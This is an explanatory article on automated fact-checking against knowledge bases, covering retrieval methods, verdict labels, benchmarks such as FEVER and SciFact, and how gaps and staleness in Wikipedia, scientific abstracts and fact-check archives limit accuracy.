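# Automated fact-checking against a knowledge base, and how it depends on the breadth and currency of the reference texts

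## How a system checks a claim against a knowledge base

Automated fact-checking uses software to assess whether a statement is true. People also check claims by hand, at organisations such as PolitiFact and at newspapers, magazines and book publishers, but one claim can take a professional several hours or days (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, 2022). Much of the research on automation follows a plan that the computer scientists Andreas Vlachos and Sebastian Riedel proposed in 2014, in which a system picks out a claim, finds evidence and produces a verdict.

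The evidence often comes from a knowledge base, a body of texts that the system's builders have decided to trust, such as Wikipedia, a set of scientific abstracts or the archive of a fact-checking organisation. Software searches these texts for passages relevant to the claim, and a language model compares the claim with the passages retrieved.

The claim "Telemundo is an English-language television network" is false, and one sentence of Wikipedia is enough to show it, because Telemundo is an American broadcaster whose programmes are in Spanish. The claim comes from the benchmark *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018). Its annotators wrote 185,445 short claims from the opening sections of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages and altered many of them, for instance by negating them or swapping one name for another. The knowledge base contains the opening sections of Wikipedia pages as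 of June 2017, and each claim is labelled "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information".

SciFact is another common benchmark, introduced in *Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020). Annotators with scientific training wrote its 1,409 claims, starting from sentences in which one research article cites another. The knowledge base holds 5,183 abstracts. Each label (supports, refutes or no information) describes how a single abstract relates to the claim, because an overall verdict on a scientific question would take a team of experts and a systematic review.

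AVeriTeC (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 real claims examined by 50 fact-checking organisations. Its evidence comes from the open web, as far as possible from pages older than the claim. Later work uses the benchmark's knowledge store, a set of web pages collected in advance for each claim. AVeriTeC adds a fourth label to the usual three, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", for claims on which sources disagree and for accurate claims that omit context that would change their meaning.

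### From a text to a query

Only some statements in a speech or article can be checked. Guo and colleagues give "I woke up at 7 am today" as an example of one that cannot, since nobody can collect evidence for it. Claim detection software drops such statements and may rank the rest by how much the public would want to know whether they are true.

A system needs to split a sentence that asserts two things. Wadden and colleagues would split the claim that airborne coronavirus droplets can travel six feet and can stay in the air for three hours, since a study could support the distance and contradict the duration. But splitting can remove context. In "we have 21 million unemployed", an example from the AVeriTeC paper, the reader can't tell who "we" are without the rest of the speech, and a search could return figures for the wrong country or year. *A Systematic Survey of Claim Verification*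 (Zerong, Li and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 198 studies, lists this loss of context among the known risks of splitting. One remedy is to add just enough context for each fragment to stand alone. The Telemundo claim states one fact about one named company, so it doesn't need splitting.

The simplest query is the claim itself. The word search that Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) built for *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* puts the claim in lower case, removes common words such as "is" and "an", and accepts any passage that contains at least one of the remaining words. For the claim that Telemundo is an English-language television network, those words are "telemundo", "english-language", "television" and "network".

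False claims work poorly as search queries, because the text that refutes them usually lacks the false part. Thorne and colleagues give the example "Fiji's largest island is Kauai". A sentence calling Kauai the oldest Hawaiian island refutes this claim, but the claim doesn't contain the word "Hawaiian". Some systems therefore turn the claim into questions, such as "In which language does Telemundo broadcast?", and search for answers.

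Other claims need a chain of searches. Pavlíček and colleagues give the invented example that the founder of Acme was born in France. To check it, a system needs one passage naming the founder, Mira, another giving Mira's birthplace, Alder, and a third placing Alder in France. It can't search for Alder until it has found the second passage. About one in six claims in FEVER requires combining several sentences. When Pavlíček and colleagues tested multi-step procedures on 293 claims against small collections, the procedures used two to nine times as many model calls as a single search, with no consistent gain in accuracy.

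### Ranking the passages

Search software has to order millions of passages by how likely they are to help. The classic method matches words, and its standard formula is BM25, which Robertson and Zaragoza (2009) set out in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*. For each word of the query it multiplies the rarity of the word by a measure of how often the word occurs in the passage, then adds up the results:

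score = sum over query words of IDF × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × length / average length))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage. IDF, the rarity weight, is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of passages in the knowledge base and n is the number that contain the word. The setting k₁ controls how quickly repeated occurrences stop adding to the score, and b controls how much the score drops for long passages. Common values are 1.2 for k₁ and 0.75 for b.

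Suppose a knowledge base has a million passages, of which 100 contain "Telemundo" and 50,000 contain "television". The rarity weights are about 9.2 and 3.0. In a passage of average length, a word that occurs once adds exactly its weight to the score, a word that occurs ten times adds 1.96 times its weight, and no amount of repetition adds more than 2.2 times. A passage that names Telemundo once (9.2) therefore outscores one that repeats "television" ten times (5.9), which is useful when the claim names something unusual. However, the method ignores meaning. A sentence about a channel for Hispanic and Latino viewers scores zero if it shares no content word with the claim, even though it tells a reader a good deal about it.

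Embedding search covers some of that gap. It uses a neural network trained to give similar lists of numbers, called embeddings, to texts with related content. Systems usually measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, treated as arrows. To compute it, the system multiplies the two lists number by number, adds the products, and divides by the lengths of both arrows. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, with lists of two numbers, a claim at (0.9, 0.4) has a cosine of 0.97 with a passage at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.10 with a passage at (−0.3, 0.9). The encoder in the system of Pavlíček and colleagues produces 768 numbers per text.

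Embeddings measure how related two texts are, not whether they agree. For example, the embeddings of "Spanish-language network" and "English-language network" will usually be close together. This helps the search find a sentence that contradicts the claim, but it also means that similarity alone cannot show whether that sentence supports or contradicts the claim.

The two methods miss different passages, so many systems run both. Their scores cannot simply be added, because a BM25 total may be 15 and a cosine never exceeds 1. *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods* (Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher, 2009) uses only the ranks. Each passage receives 1/(60 + rank) from every list it appears on, and the system sorts the passages by their totals. The ranks below are invented for the Telemundo claim.

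| Passage | Rank by words | Rank by embedding | Sum | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence of Telemundo's page | 1 | 2 | 1/61 + 1/62 = 0.0325 | 1 |
| Sentence on American television networks in general | 5 | 5 | 1/65 + 1/65 = 0.0308 | 2 |
| Sentence on an English-language network in Canada | 2 | 12 | 1/62 + 1/72 = 0.0300 | 3 |
| Sentence on a channel for Hispanic and Latino viewers | not found | 1 | 1/61 = 0.0164 | 4 |

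The 60 keeps a single list from determining the outcome. Without it, the last passage in the table would score 1/1 and come second. With it, if each list stops at 40 passages, any passage on both lists beats any passage on only one, since two fortieth places give 2/100 = 0.02 and one first place gives 1/61, or about 0.016. The exact constant matters little. In a pilot test, Cormack and colleagues fused 30 rankings and measured mean average precision, which is higher when relevant documents are ranked nearer the top. Mean average precision was 0.2072 with a constant of 0, 0.2145 with 60 and 0.2098 with 500, compared with 0.2016 for the best single ranking.

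The retrieved shortlist is still rough because the encoder processed each passage separately, before anyone had made the claim. A re-ranker reads the claim and one passage together and scores the pair. This is far too slow for a whole knowledge base but quick enough for a shortlist. Pavlíček and colleagues re-rank at most 40 candidates and pass on the best eight or fewer, totaling no more than 16,000 characters. For the Telemundo claim, a good re-ranker should keep the opening sentence at the top and rank the passage about the Canadian network lower.

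### The verdict

The last model, the judge, gets the claim and the short set of passages. In 2018 the judge was typically a classifier trained to recognise whether one text follows from another or contradicts it. Zerong and colleagues describe a shift since then towards prompting large language models. Pavlíček and colleagues use a nine-billion-parameter model as the judge, which returns a verdict, a stance and a confidence for each passage, the passages it cites and a written justification.

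The claim that Telemundo is an English-language broadcaster should be refuted, because the opening sentence of its page calls it an American Spanish-language broadcaster. The system that Yin and Roth (2018) presented in *TwoWingOS* found that sentence and a second relevant one from the same page, but answered "supported". Both "Spanish-language" and "English-language" were missing from its vocabulary. The program had started each of them off with random numbers, which gave it no usable information about the difference between the two terms.

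Current models split unfamiliar words into known pieces and should not fail in this way, but they fail in other ways. Pavlíček and colleagues describe a FEVER claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search returned the sentence that contradicts the claim. The judge model concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but gave "supported" in the verdict field of the same reply. A safety rule then changed the answer to "not enough information" because it found no passage supporting the verdict. When they gave identical packets to ten judge models, eight produced some replies whose verdict contradicted the model's own reading of the passages.

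Even a correct verdict does not necessarily establish that a claim is true. Guo and colleagues recommend the labels "supported" and "refuted" over "true" and "false" because in many cases the system never assesses the evidence itself. Thorne (2022), in *Evidence-based verification and correction of textual claims*, likewise describes the label as a relation between claim and evidence, and disclaims any attempt to build a "truth-teller machine". In FEVER's copy of Wikipedia, one page ranked Pakistan's economy 41st in the world and another 42nd, so a system could support or refute either figure, depending on the page it found.

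### "Not enough evidence" and "refuted"

A verdict of "refuted" requires a text that contradicts the claim, while "not enough evidence" means that the texts found do not settle the matter. FEVER's guidelines illustrate the difference with the claim "Shakira is Canadian". Wikipedia calls the singer Colombian, but this does not refute the claim, because people can hold two citizenships. Thorne and colleagues therefore told annotators to choose "not enough information" unless they found more explicit evidence, such as a refusal of Canadian citizenship.

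It is not always clear whether a passage refutes a claim. Another FEVER claim says Philip D'Antoni directed the film *Bullitt*. The annotators marked it as refuted by a sentence that lists Peter Yates as director and D'Antoni as producer, although films can have two directors. Thorne describes the standard as whether the evidence would give an average person strong reason to believe the claim is false, but people and models apply that standard differently. Pavlíček and colleagues found their judge stricter than the annotators. For example, it did not count a passage calling *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* a science-fiction film as refuting the claim that it is a horror film.

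If the knowledge base has no page on Telemundo, the search will still return its highest-ranked passages, perhaps about American networks, most of which broadcast in English. These passages don't settle the claim, so the right verdict is "not enough evidence". A system that treated missing evidence as refutation would be right about this claim only by accident. It would also refute "Telemundo is a Spanish-language television network" for the same reason, so its verdicts would reflect what the knowledge base covers and tell the user nothing about Telemundo.

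A system can respond properly even when its search fails. Yin and Roth report a claim about the film *Home for the Holidays* for which the search returned five wrong pages, including one on a song of the same name. Their system judged none of the sentences to be evidence and answered "not enough information". This was wrong according to the benchmark's label, since Wikipedia contained the evidence, but it was right given the pages the search had found.

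Irrelevant text misleads a fact-checking system less than related but inconclusive text. Pavlíček and colleagues' test claims included 65 from FEVER and its successor FEVER 2.0 whose correct label was "not enough information". The system got one wrong out of the 39 claims for which a small test collection held nothing on the subject. It got 15 wrong out of the other 26, for which the collection held sentences that belonged to a closely related claim, and nearly all of these errors were firm verdicts.

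Training can make a system more likely to mistake related but uninformative sentences for proof. FEVER's undecidable claims come with no evidence, so Thorne and colleagues had to supply some to train their classifier. They trained one version on claims paired with random Wikipedia sentences and another on claims paired with sentences from the most similar page. The version trained on random sentences learned to associate useless evidence with unrelated text, which led to this mistake. Its accuracy, counting only answers with correct evidence, was 23.5%, against 32.6% for the other version.

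### Three links

A verdict that rests on evidence depends on a chain. The evidence must be in the knowledge base, the search must retrieve it, and the judge must read it correctly. Suppose the knowledge base covers 70% of the claims, the search finds the evidence for 80% of those, and the judge reads it correctly in 90% of the cases where it arrives. The share of claims that get a correct, evidence-based verdict is

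0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.50

These figures are illustrative, and measured losses at each step vary considerably with the size of the collection. In this example, 30 of every 100 claims fail because the knowledge base lacks the evidence, 14 because the search misses it and about 6 because the judge misreads it. Complete coverage would help most, raising the number of claims checked correctly from 50 to 72, compared with 63 for a perfect search and 56 for a perfect judge. Even together, a better search and a better judge could not raise it past 70, because neither can use a text that is not there. An out-of-date collection fails in the same way as a narrow one, because an encyclopedia copied last year lacks the evidence for a claim about last week.

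Multiplying the success rates of the stages gives the exact rate for the whole system only if each rate is measured on the claims that the previous stage handled correctly. Using a judge's score on clean, hand-picked evidence will overstate the system's accuracy, because the evidence retrieved in practice also contains distracting passages.

Measured accuracy can also be well above the product, for reasons that have little to do with the knowledge base. One reason is model memory, which is what a language model learned in training and can recall without searching. A current model may well recall that Telemundo broadcasts in Spanish and label a contrary claim "refuted" without retrieving a page. The score then overstates the knowledge base's coverage. Memory is least likely to help with obscure subjects or events later than the training data.

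Guessing can raise accuracy further. If the system in the example picked one of three equally common labels at random whenever the chain broke, it would be right on a third of the remaining 50%, and its accuracy would be 67%. When one label dominates, a program can score well above chance without any evidence. In AVeriTeC's test set, 62% of the claims are refuted, so a program that always answered "refuted" would score 62%. Claims whose correct label is "not enough evidence" also make accuracy harder to interpret, since a system that searches badly and abstains gets them right.

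Benchmarks can partly detect when a system gives the right label without the right evidence by asking for both. The best system that Thorne and colleagues built for FEVER labeled 50.9% of the test claims correctly, but only 31.9% when a supported or refuted verdict also had to come with the right sentences. Lucky guesses don't explain the whole gap. Thorne and colleagues reviewed 961 answers marked wrong for their label or evidence, and in 22% of them the system had retrieved valid evidence that the annotators had missed.

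## What encyclopedias, scientific abstracts and fact-check archives leave out

Most knowledge bases hold texts that people wrote for other purposes. Wikipedia's volunteers want articles they can back with sources, journals want new findings, and fact-checkers want to answer rumours while they are spreading. These aims determine what each collection contains and how long new information takes to appear there.

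### Wikipedia

Under Wikipedia's notability guideline, a subject normally gets an article only if reliable publications independent of it have covered it in some depth. Few village councillors or small firms have had that kind of coverage, so most claims about them have no article to check against. A separate verifiability policy lets editors add only what a reliable source has already published, so even articles about famous people leave out facts that no such source has reported.

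Wikipedia editors often update a page within minutes when a well-known person dies or an election result comes in. New information on less prominent subjects is added only after a source has published it and a volunteer has noticed. Newcomers to English Wikipedia must submit new articles for review until they have had an account for four days and made ten edits. Medical information takes longer to appear because Wikipedia asks editors to rely on review articles and clinical guidelines instead of single studies.

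English Wikipedia passed seven million articles in 2025. Most of the other editions, in more than 300 languages, are far smaller. Article counts can also mislead. The edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, has about six million articles, but a bot wrote most of them.

FEVER's June 2017 copy of Wikipedia has no evidence on later events and outdated evidence on facts that have since changed. Theresa May was Britain's prime minister at the time, so a system using this copy has evidence for the claim that she still is. The copy also includes only the opening section of each page, which usually leaves out details such as a film's full cast or a town's history. FEVER scores do not reflect these gaps, because the annotators wrote the claims from the same copy.

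A similar circularity affects FActScore, a measure of how accurate a model's long answers are. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked three systems of the time to write biographies of 183 people. Annotators split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and looked them up in English Wikipedia. The score of a biography is

score = facts that Wikipedia supports / all facts in the biography

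and a system's score is the average over the biographies it agreed to write. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which had a search engine, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the people mentioned most often to 16% for the rarest.

Min and colleagues selected 183 people who all had Wikipedia pages, which makes Wikipedia look like a more complete reference than it is. An accurate biography of someone without a page would score close to zero, and the "rare" people in the study are rare only among those Wikipedia covers.

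The label "not supported" also combines facts that Wikipedia contradicts with facts it does not mention. Min and colleagues sorted 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI. A sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. Seven were missing from pages where a reader would expect them, such as the actress Julia Faye's appearance in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Five were subjective, and the remaining five were irrelevant facts, annotators' mistakes or inconsistencies within Wikipedia. One annotator wrongly marked as unsupported the statement that Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul*, which is on the newspaper's page but not on his own. The automatic version of FActScore searches only the person's own page, so it would miss this too.

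Min and colleagues estimated how many unsupported facts were true by searching the whole web for 30 that ChatGPT had written about rare people. They confirmed three (10%), including that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir about female genital mutilation. A sample this small is compatible with rates from about 2% to 27%, and a fact that no web page confirms may still be true. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the measure, keeps the biographies and the assumption that Wikipedia covers their subjects well enough.

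Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, chose subjects without first consulting Wikipedia. They had OpenAI's gpt-5-mini write an encyclopedia article from memory about the American engineer Vannevar Bush. Software removed duplicates and generic terms such as "engineer" from the article's links, and the model wrote articles about the remaining ones. Repeating these steps with each new article produced about a million articles. In a random sample of 1,000, English Wikipedia had a page for only 567 of the subjects.

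A second model then compared up to ten claims from each article with the Wikipedia page, where there was one. Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims and refuted 1.2%. The other 30.5% got a verdict of not enough evidence. Coverage fell with distance from the starting article:

| Links from Vannevar Bush | Subjects with a Wikipedia page | Supported | Refuted | Not enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
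| 1 | 10 of 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 184 of 200 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 168 of 200 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 134 of 200 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 111 of 200 | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
| 6 | 102 of 200 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The last three columns describe only subjects that have a page. Even for those subjects, Wikipedia gives less detail the more obscure they are.

Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model contains knowledge that Wikipedia cannot confirm. This is probably true of some claims, but the figures do not show how many. If a model invents a detail about an obscure bridge, probably no page contradicts it, so invented details also end up under "not enough evidence". The refuted share is the least certain of the three. When a person reviewed 99 verdicts, 33 of each type, they judged 37 claims supported, 24 refuted and 38 undecided.

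Other websites cover part of the gap. For the 433 subjects without a Wikipedia page, Saeed and Razniewski searched 133 selected sites, including government sites, academic publishers and news agencies. They found usable evidence on 311 of these subjects. It supported 57.6% of the claims and left 41.8% undecided. The remaining 122 of the original 1,000 subjects had no usable evidence from either source.

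The gaps vary by subject. Saeed and Razniewski cite evidence that Wikipedia favours Western subjects and men. They also had models write articles on set topics. Wikipedia had pages for 83.0% of the subjects DeepSeek-V3 wrote about on the US civil rights movement, 75.7% on ancient Babylon and 70.3% on Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia.

These percentages measure how many of the subjects a language model selected for linking are missing from Wikipedia. They can't be read as the share of verdicts that go wrong as a result, because people do not ask about subjects in the same proportions and a checker that finds no page can still answer "not enough evidence".

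### Scientific abstracts

A finding reaches a collection of abstracts after researchers have written it up, a journal has accepted it and a database has listed it. PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of more than 38 million biomedical research records, usually lists an article within days of receiving its record from the publisher. But peer review commonly takes months, and in slow fields it can take more than a year.

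Researchers can avoid the wait by posting a preprint, a version that no journal has reviewed yet. PubMed lists preprints only when the US National Institutes of Health supported the research. A checker limited to PubMed will therefore miss many findings while they are new, which is often when people argue about them. A checker that accepts all preprints will get these findings sooner, along with some that reviewers would have rejected.

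Benchmark collections are much smaller and older. Wadden and colleagues built SciFact's collection around articles from well-regarded journals that already had at least ten citations. Articles take time to collect ten citations, so the collection favoured established findings from the start. The test claims came from sentences citing these articles, so the collection, like FEVER's, was bound to contain texts relevant to them. A member of the public could easily ask about something it does not cover.

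When a journal retracts an article, saved copies of it do not change. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study that linked hydroxychloroquine to higher death rates in Covid-19 patients. Three of its authors retracted it thirteen days later because they could no longer vouch for the data. A fact-checking system that relies on a copy of the literature made in between would still treat the abstract as evidence, with no warning. *The Lancet* did not retract Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper on the MMR vaccine and autism until 2010, so for twelve years even an up-to-date collection would have included it without a retraction notice.

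An abstract is typically 200 to 300 words. A clinical trial may measure dozens of outcomes, and the abstract usually reports the main one and a few others. Rare side effects, results for particular age groups and details of the method often appear only in the full text. A system that searches abstracts would return "not enough evidence" for a claim about such a result, even though the full text contains the evidence. That verdict is correct under SciFact's labels.

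Counter-evidence is especially likely to be missing. Researchers write up studies that found no effect less often than studies that found one, so a claim that a supplement works may have a few supporting abstracts while the studies that found no effect remain unpublished. Some scientific claims also have more evidence than others, and a relevant abstract may be worded differently from the claim. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) found that this mismatch was the main cause of errors on ClimateCheck, a benchmark that compares informal climate claims with scientific abstracts.

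### Fact-check archives

Fact-checkers can examine only a few claims a day. *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (2023) describes how staff chose these claims at the British charity Full Fact and at a mainstream news organisation. At both, editors and fact-checkers made the first selection together at the start of the day. One news editor said the criteria were spread, severity and amplification. Claims that were not selected might come up again on a later day.

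Fact-checkers also leave some finished work unpublished. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) explains that this tilts published checks towards clear-cut cases and claims that proved false or misleading. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, paid for many fact-checks through a programme with a similar bias. According to PolitiFact, Meta flagged posts to fact-checkers, who chose which to examine, and the programme focused on claims that the evidence clearly showed to be misleading or false.

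As a result, the archives contain few true claims. In *Fact-check?* (2026), only 8.0% of professional fact-checkers' verdicts were "true" or "mostly true", although about half of the posts that social media users asked to have checked were accurate. The share varies by organisation. Lee and colleagues (2023), whose count the paper cites, found that 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of those on the rumour-checking site Snopes rated a claim true or mostly true.

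The imbalance was even greater when *Are Fact-Checking Tools Helpful?* (2024) ran claims about Covid-19 through Google's fact-check search tool. Of 272 relevant verdicts, 217 were "false", 32 "partly false", 22 "unratable" and one "true". The claims came from a set that fact-checkers had already examined, so this test was unlikely to find many true ones.

A fact-check archive is much more useful for refuting false rumours than for confirming accurate posts. If a system copied the verdict of the most similar claim in the archive, and the matches followed the proportions in *Fact-check?*, it would call about 8% of posts true when about 50% were. The archive also has little on claims that circulate in small groups or are only a few hours old.

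The number of articles in an archive overstates its breadth because organisations often check the same claims. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) found that only 22% of the political narratives in its data had a fact-check from a single organisation. Several organisations tended to check the narratives that were prominent or easy to debunk.

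### ClaimReview

ClaimReview is a standard way of labelling fact-checks so that search engines can recognise and interpret them. It is part of Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing web pages to software. Fact-checkers add a short piece of code to each article, with fields for the claim, the person who made it, the organisation that checked it and the verdict (Poynter, 2025). Without these fields, a program would have to find the claim in several pages of prose.

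Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025) gives a total of over 200,000 fact-checks since 2015. Anyone can search tagged articles through Google's Fact Check Explorer. Early versions handled long claims badly because, according to *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021), the underlying Google search was not designed for long queries.

Until 2025, publishers who tagged a fact-check with the markup could have a summary of it appear in Google's search results for the claim, according to the company's guide for website owners, *Fact check (ClaimReview) structured data*. On 12 June 2025, Google (2025) announced that it would phase out this display and six others because its analysis showed that they were not commonly used and no longer added much for users. In September, it removed ClaimReview from the reports that show publishers how their pages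 appear in search.

Google said that the change would not affect how it ranks pages or the use of the markup outside its search engine. Full Fact, which received money from Google's charitable arm between 2019 and 2025, disputes that the display had little value. It cites figures, reported by Google under EU rules, that show people in the EU saw fact-checks over 120 million times in six months of 2024. It also argues that the change effectively gives fact-checks lower priority.

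The direct effect on automated fact-checking is small, since programs can still read the tags. The indirect effect could be larger, because fact-checkers now have less reason to add the tags, and if they stop, their new articles will be harder to collect.

### Matching a new claim to one already checked

Politicians and social media users repeat claims, so an archive of past fact-checks can be useful even though each check is slow. *That is a Known Lie* (Shaar, Babulkov and colleagues, 2020) mentions a claim that President Trump had made over 80 times, and cites research showing that, for some viral claims, over half of the spread happens within ten minutes of posting. Software can recognise a claim that has already been checked in that time, which is too short for a person to check a new one.

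Shaar and colleagues proposed searching for earlier fact-checks after a system has decided that a claim is worth checking and before it looks for evidence. The system ranks previously checked claims, putting those that would help verify the new claim at the top. The researchers built two test collections. One has 16,636 claims from PolitiFact and 768 pairs, each made up of a politician's sentence and an earlier check that PolitiFact linked to it in a report on a speech or debate. The other has 10,396 claims from Snopes and 1,000 tweets that each matched one of them.

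Some new claims are easy to match to an earlier fact-check. The statement that Richard Nixon released tax returns while under audit appeared word for word in PolitiFact's archive. Other pairs share almost no words, and in a sample of 100 PolitiFact pairs, 48 were too different for simple text matching. To find such matches, Shaar and colleagues compared each new claim with the checked claim, the article's title and its full text. They used both BM25 and embeddings, and trained another model to combine the scores and ranks.

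A matching fact-check does not always settle whether a claim is true. One pair links "Hillary wants to give amnesty" to a check of the statement that Hillary Clinton "wants to have open borders". The article may well help a journalist, but amnesty for people already in a country is a different policy from open borders, so a verdict on one does not apply to the other. A system that copied the article's verdict would be wrong here, even though the match counts as correct.

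The task has since grown to many languages. In *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025), programs competed to match social media posts to fact-checked claims. The full list had 272,447 claims, 145,287 of them in English. The matching posts came from links that fact-checkers had placed in their ClaimReview code and from the warnings that Facebook and Instagram attached to flagged posts.

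One example is a German post that argues that elections only serve to legitimise a foreign administration. It corresponds to the checked claim "Germany is an occupied country", which the post never states outright. The system built by the team TIFIN India would process such a post as follows:

1. A language model translates the post and all the checked claims into English.
2. An embedding search keeps the 50 claims most similar to the post.
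3. A larger language model reads these 50 claims and picks out the ten best.
4. Reciprocal rank fusion merges these ten with the embedding search's own top ten to give a final list of ten.

The competition's measure, success@10, is the share of posts for which the final ten include at least one correct claim.

| System | Post and claim in the same language | Languages may differ |
|---|---|---|
| PINGAN AI, the winner | 96.0% | 85.9% |
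| TIFIN India | 93.8% | 81.0% |
| E5-Large, an embedding model used as it comes | 85.9% | 63.7% |
| BM25 on English translations | 81.2% | 60.3% |

The winner found a correct claim for every Malay post and 99.5% of Thai posts, with fewer than 700 claims to search in each language. It found one for 91.6% of English posts, with 145,287 claims to search. The number of claims is not the only factor, since the winner scored 98.6% in Arabic with 21,153 claims and 92.6% in Polish with 8,796. Polish was one of two languages for which the organisers supplied no training examples.

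Two features of the data lower the scores. Peng and colleagues found that about 15% of the links in the original dataset depend on an image or video, which a text search cannot use. The answer key also omits many valid matches, so a program may lose points for finding one.

More importantly, the scores are higher because the organisers collected only posts that had a matching claim. In practice many posts will have none. If one post in five repeated a checked claim, the winning system would find the match for about 19 posts out of 100. It would also return ten claims for each of the 80 posts without a match, so a person or another model would have to reject 800 wrong suggestions. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, tested how well language models recognise checked claims across languages and considered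 them promising for this.

### The supply of new fact-checks

An archive stays current only if fact-checkers keep adding to it. The Duke Reporters' Lab, at Duke University in the US, has counted fact-checking projects around the world since 2014. In *2026 census*, Ryan (2026) reports 437 active projects on 1 June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Ten projects started in 2025 and more than 30 stopped. It was the first year in the Lab's records in which closures outnumbered openings three to one. *The Washington Post* abandoned its Fact Checker column after almost 20 years, and Logically Facts, based in Ireland, closed after it lost income from Meta and TikTok.

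The remaining projects work in 116 countries and 70 languages, and there are still more than twice as many as ten years ago. But in a survey by the International Fact-Checking Network, three-quarters of more than 100 organisations described themselves as financially vulnerable or in crisis, and more than a third had cut staff in 2025.

The Lab revises its past totals when it discovers projects it had missed, so figures from different years' reports are hard to compare. The drop since the 2025 report is just over 1% if measured against the 443 projects counted at the time, but about 4% on the Lab's revised figures. Ryan (2025) found in *2025 census* that the number of articles, which matters more to an archive than the number of organisations, had fallen by about 6%.

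Meta has ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and replaced it with Community Notes, short comments that users write and rate. According to Meta's page *Community Notes*, updated on 9 September 2026, the company is also testing the notes in 16 Latin American countries. Once it is confident that they work well, it intends to publish notes there and move away from fact-checking. The page lists no changes in other countries. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, has urged it to keep both fact-checking and Community Notes, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

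A Community Note can be up to 500 characters long and must link to a source. It appears only if enough contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. A note gives a knowledge base less information than a fact-check, which sets out the evidence at length and gives a verdict. Notes also cover different posts. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked.

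The end of the US programme also removes the warnings on flagged posts, one of the two sources from which the SemEval organisers collected their pairs, at least for new American material. It is harder to say how much the loss of any one fact-checker will affect automated systems. The archive may lose only duplicates where several organisations check the same rumours, but when a country or language has a single project, its closure ends the supply of new checks.

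## Experiments that change which knowledge base is searched

A fact-checking system may do badly on a set of claims because of its texts or its software. An experiment can separate the two causes by changing the texts while keeping the claims and software fixed. Stammbach, Zhang and Ash did this in *The Choice of Knowledge Base in Automated Claim Checking* (2021; final version 2023), using four sources and six sets of claims.

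### One system, four sources

The system came from earlier work on FEVER. For each claim, BM25 picks five documents. A classifier then scores every sentence in them from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be evidence, and a second classifier uses the five best sentences to give a verdict on the claim. Both classifiers were trained on FEVER and Wikipedia, and Stammbach and colleagues did not retrain them for the other claims.

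The sources were the opening sections of Wikipedia articles from 2017 that FEVER uses, 77 million scientific abstracts from 1990 to 2020, about two million *New York Times* articles from 2000 to early 2021, and Google. For Google, the system read only the short previews of the top ten results.

The claims came from FEVER, SciFact and four other collections: Climate-FEVER (1,381 claims about climate change), 70 statements from the 2016 US election debates, 930 claims based on search engine queries, and Fool Me Twice, whose 1,169 claims were written by players of a game that rewards hard-to-check claims. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

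| Source | FEVER | SciFact | Climate-FEVER | Debates | Search queries | Fool Me Twice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 38 | 38 | 34 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 21 |
| Wikipedia | 74 | 39 | 43 | 1 | 38 | 24 | 37 |
| Scientific abstracts | 47 | 60 | 45 | 1 | 31 | 9 | 32 |
| *New York Times* | 55 | 39 | 43 | 10 | 36 | 16 | 33 |
| Google | 72 | 50 | 36 | 26 | 61 | 40 | 47 |
| All four | 75 | 59 | 47 | 21 | 54 | 41 | 50 |

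Without evidence, the system almost always answered "not enough information", so the top row mostly reflects how many claims have that label. Searching Wikipedia raised the score over that baseline by 36 points on FEVER and 1 point on SciFact. Searching scientific abstracts raised it by 9 points on FEVER and 22 on SciFact.

One of the climate claims is that global warming is driving polar bears toward extinction. When the system searched Wikipedia, it retrieved a sentence listing the polar bear among species endangered by habitat loss, the title of an article about bear hunting, and a line about bees, and it answered "not enough information". When it searched the abstracts, it found one predicting that polar bears would largely disappear from the southern parts of their range by mid-century, and it correctly answered "supported".

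With a poorly matched collection, most of the system's errors were verdicts of "not enough information" on claims that were really supported or refuted. Averaged over the tests with a single source, 76 of every 100 claims were supported or refuted. The system gave the right verdict on 26 of these, the opposite verdict on 3, and "not enough information" on 47.

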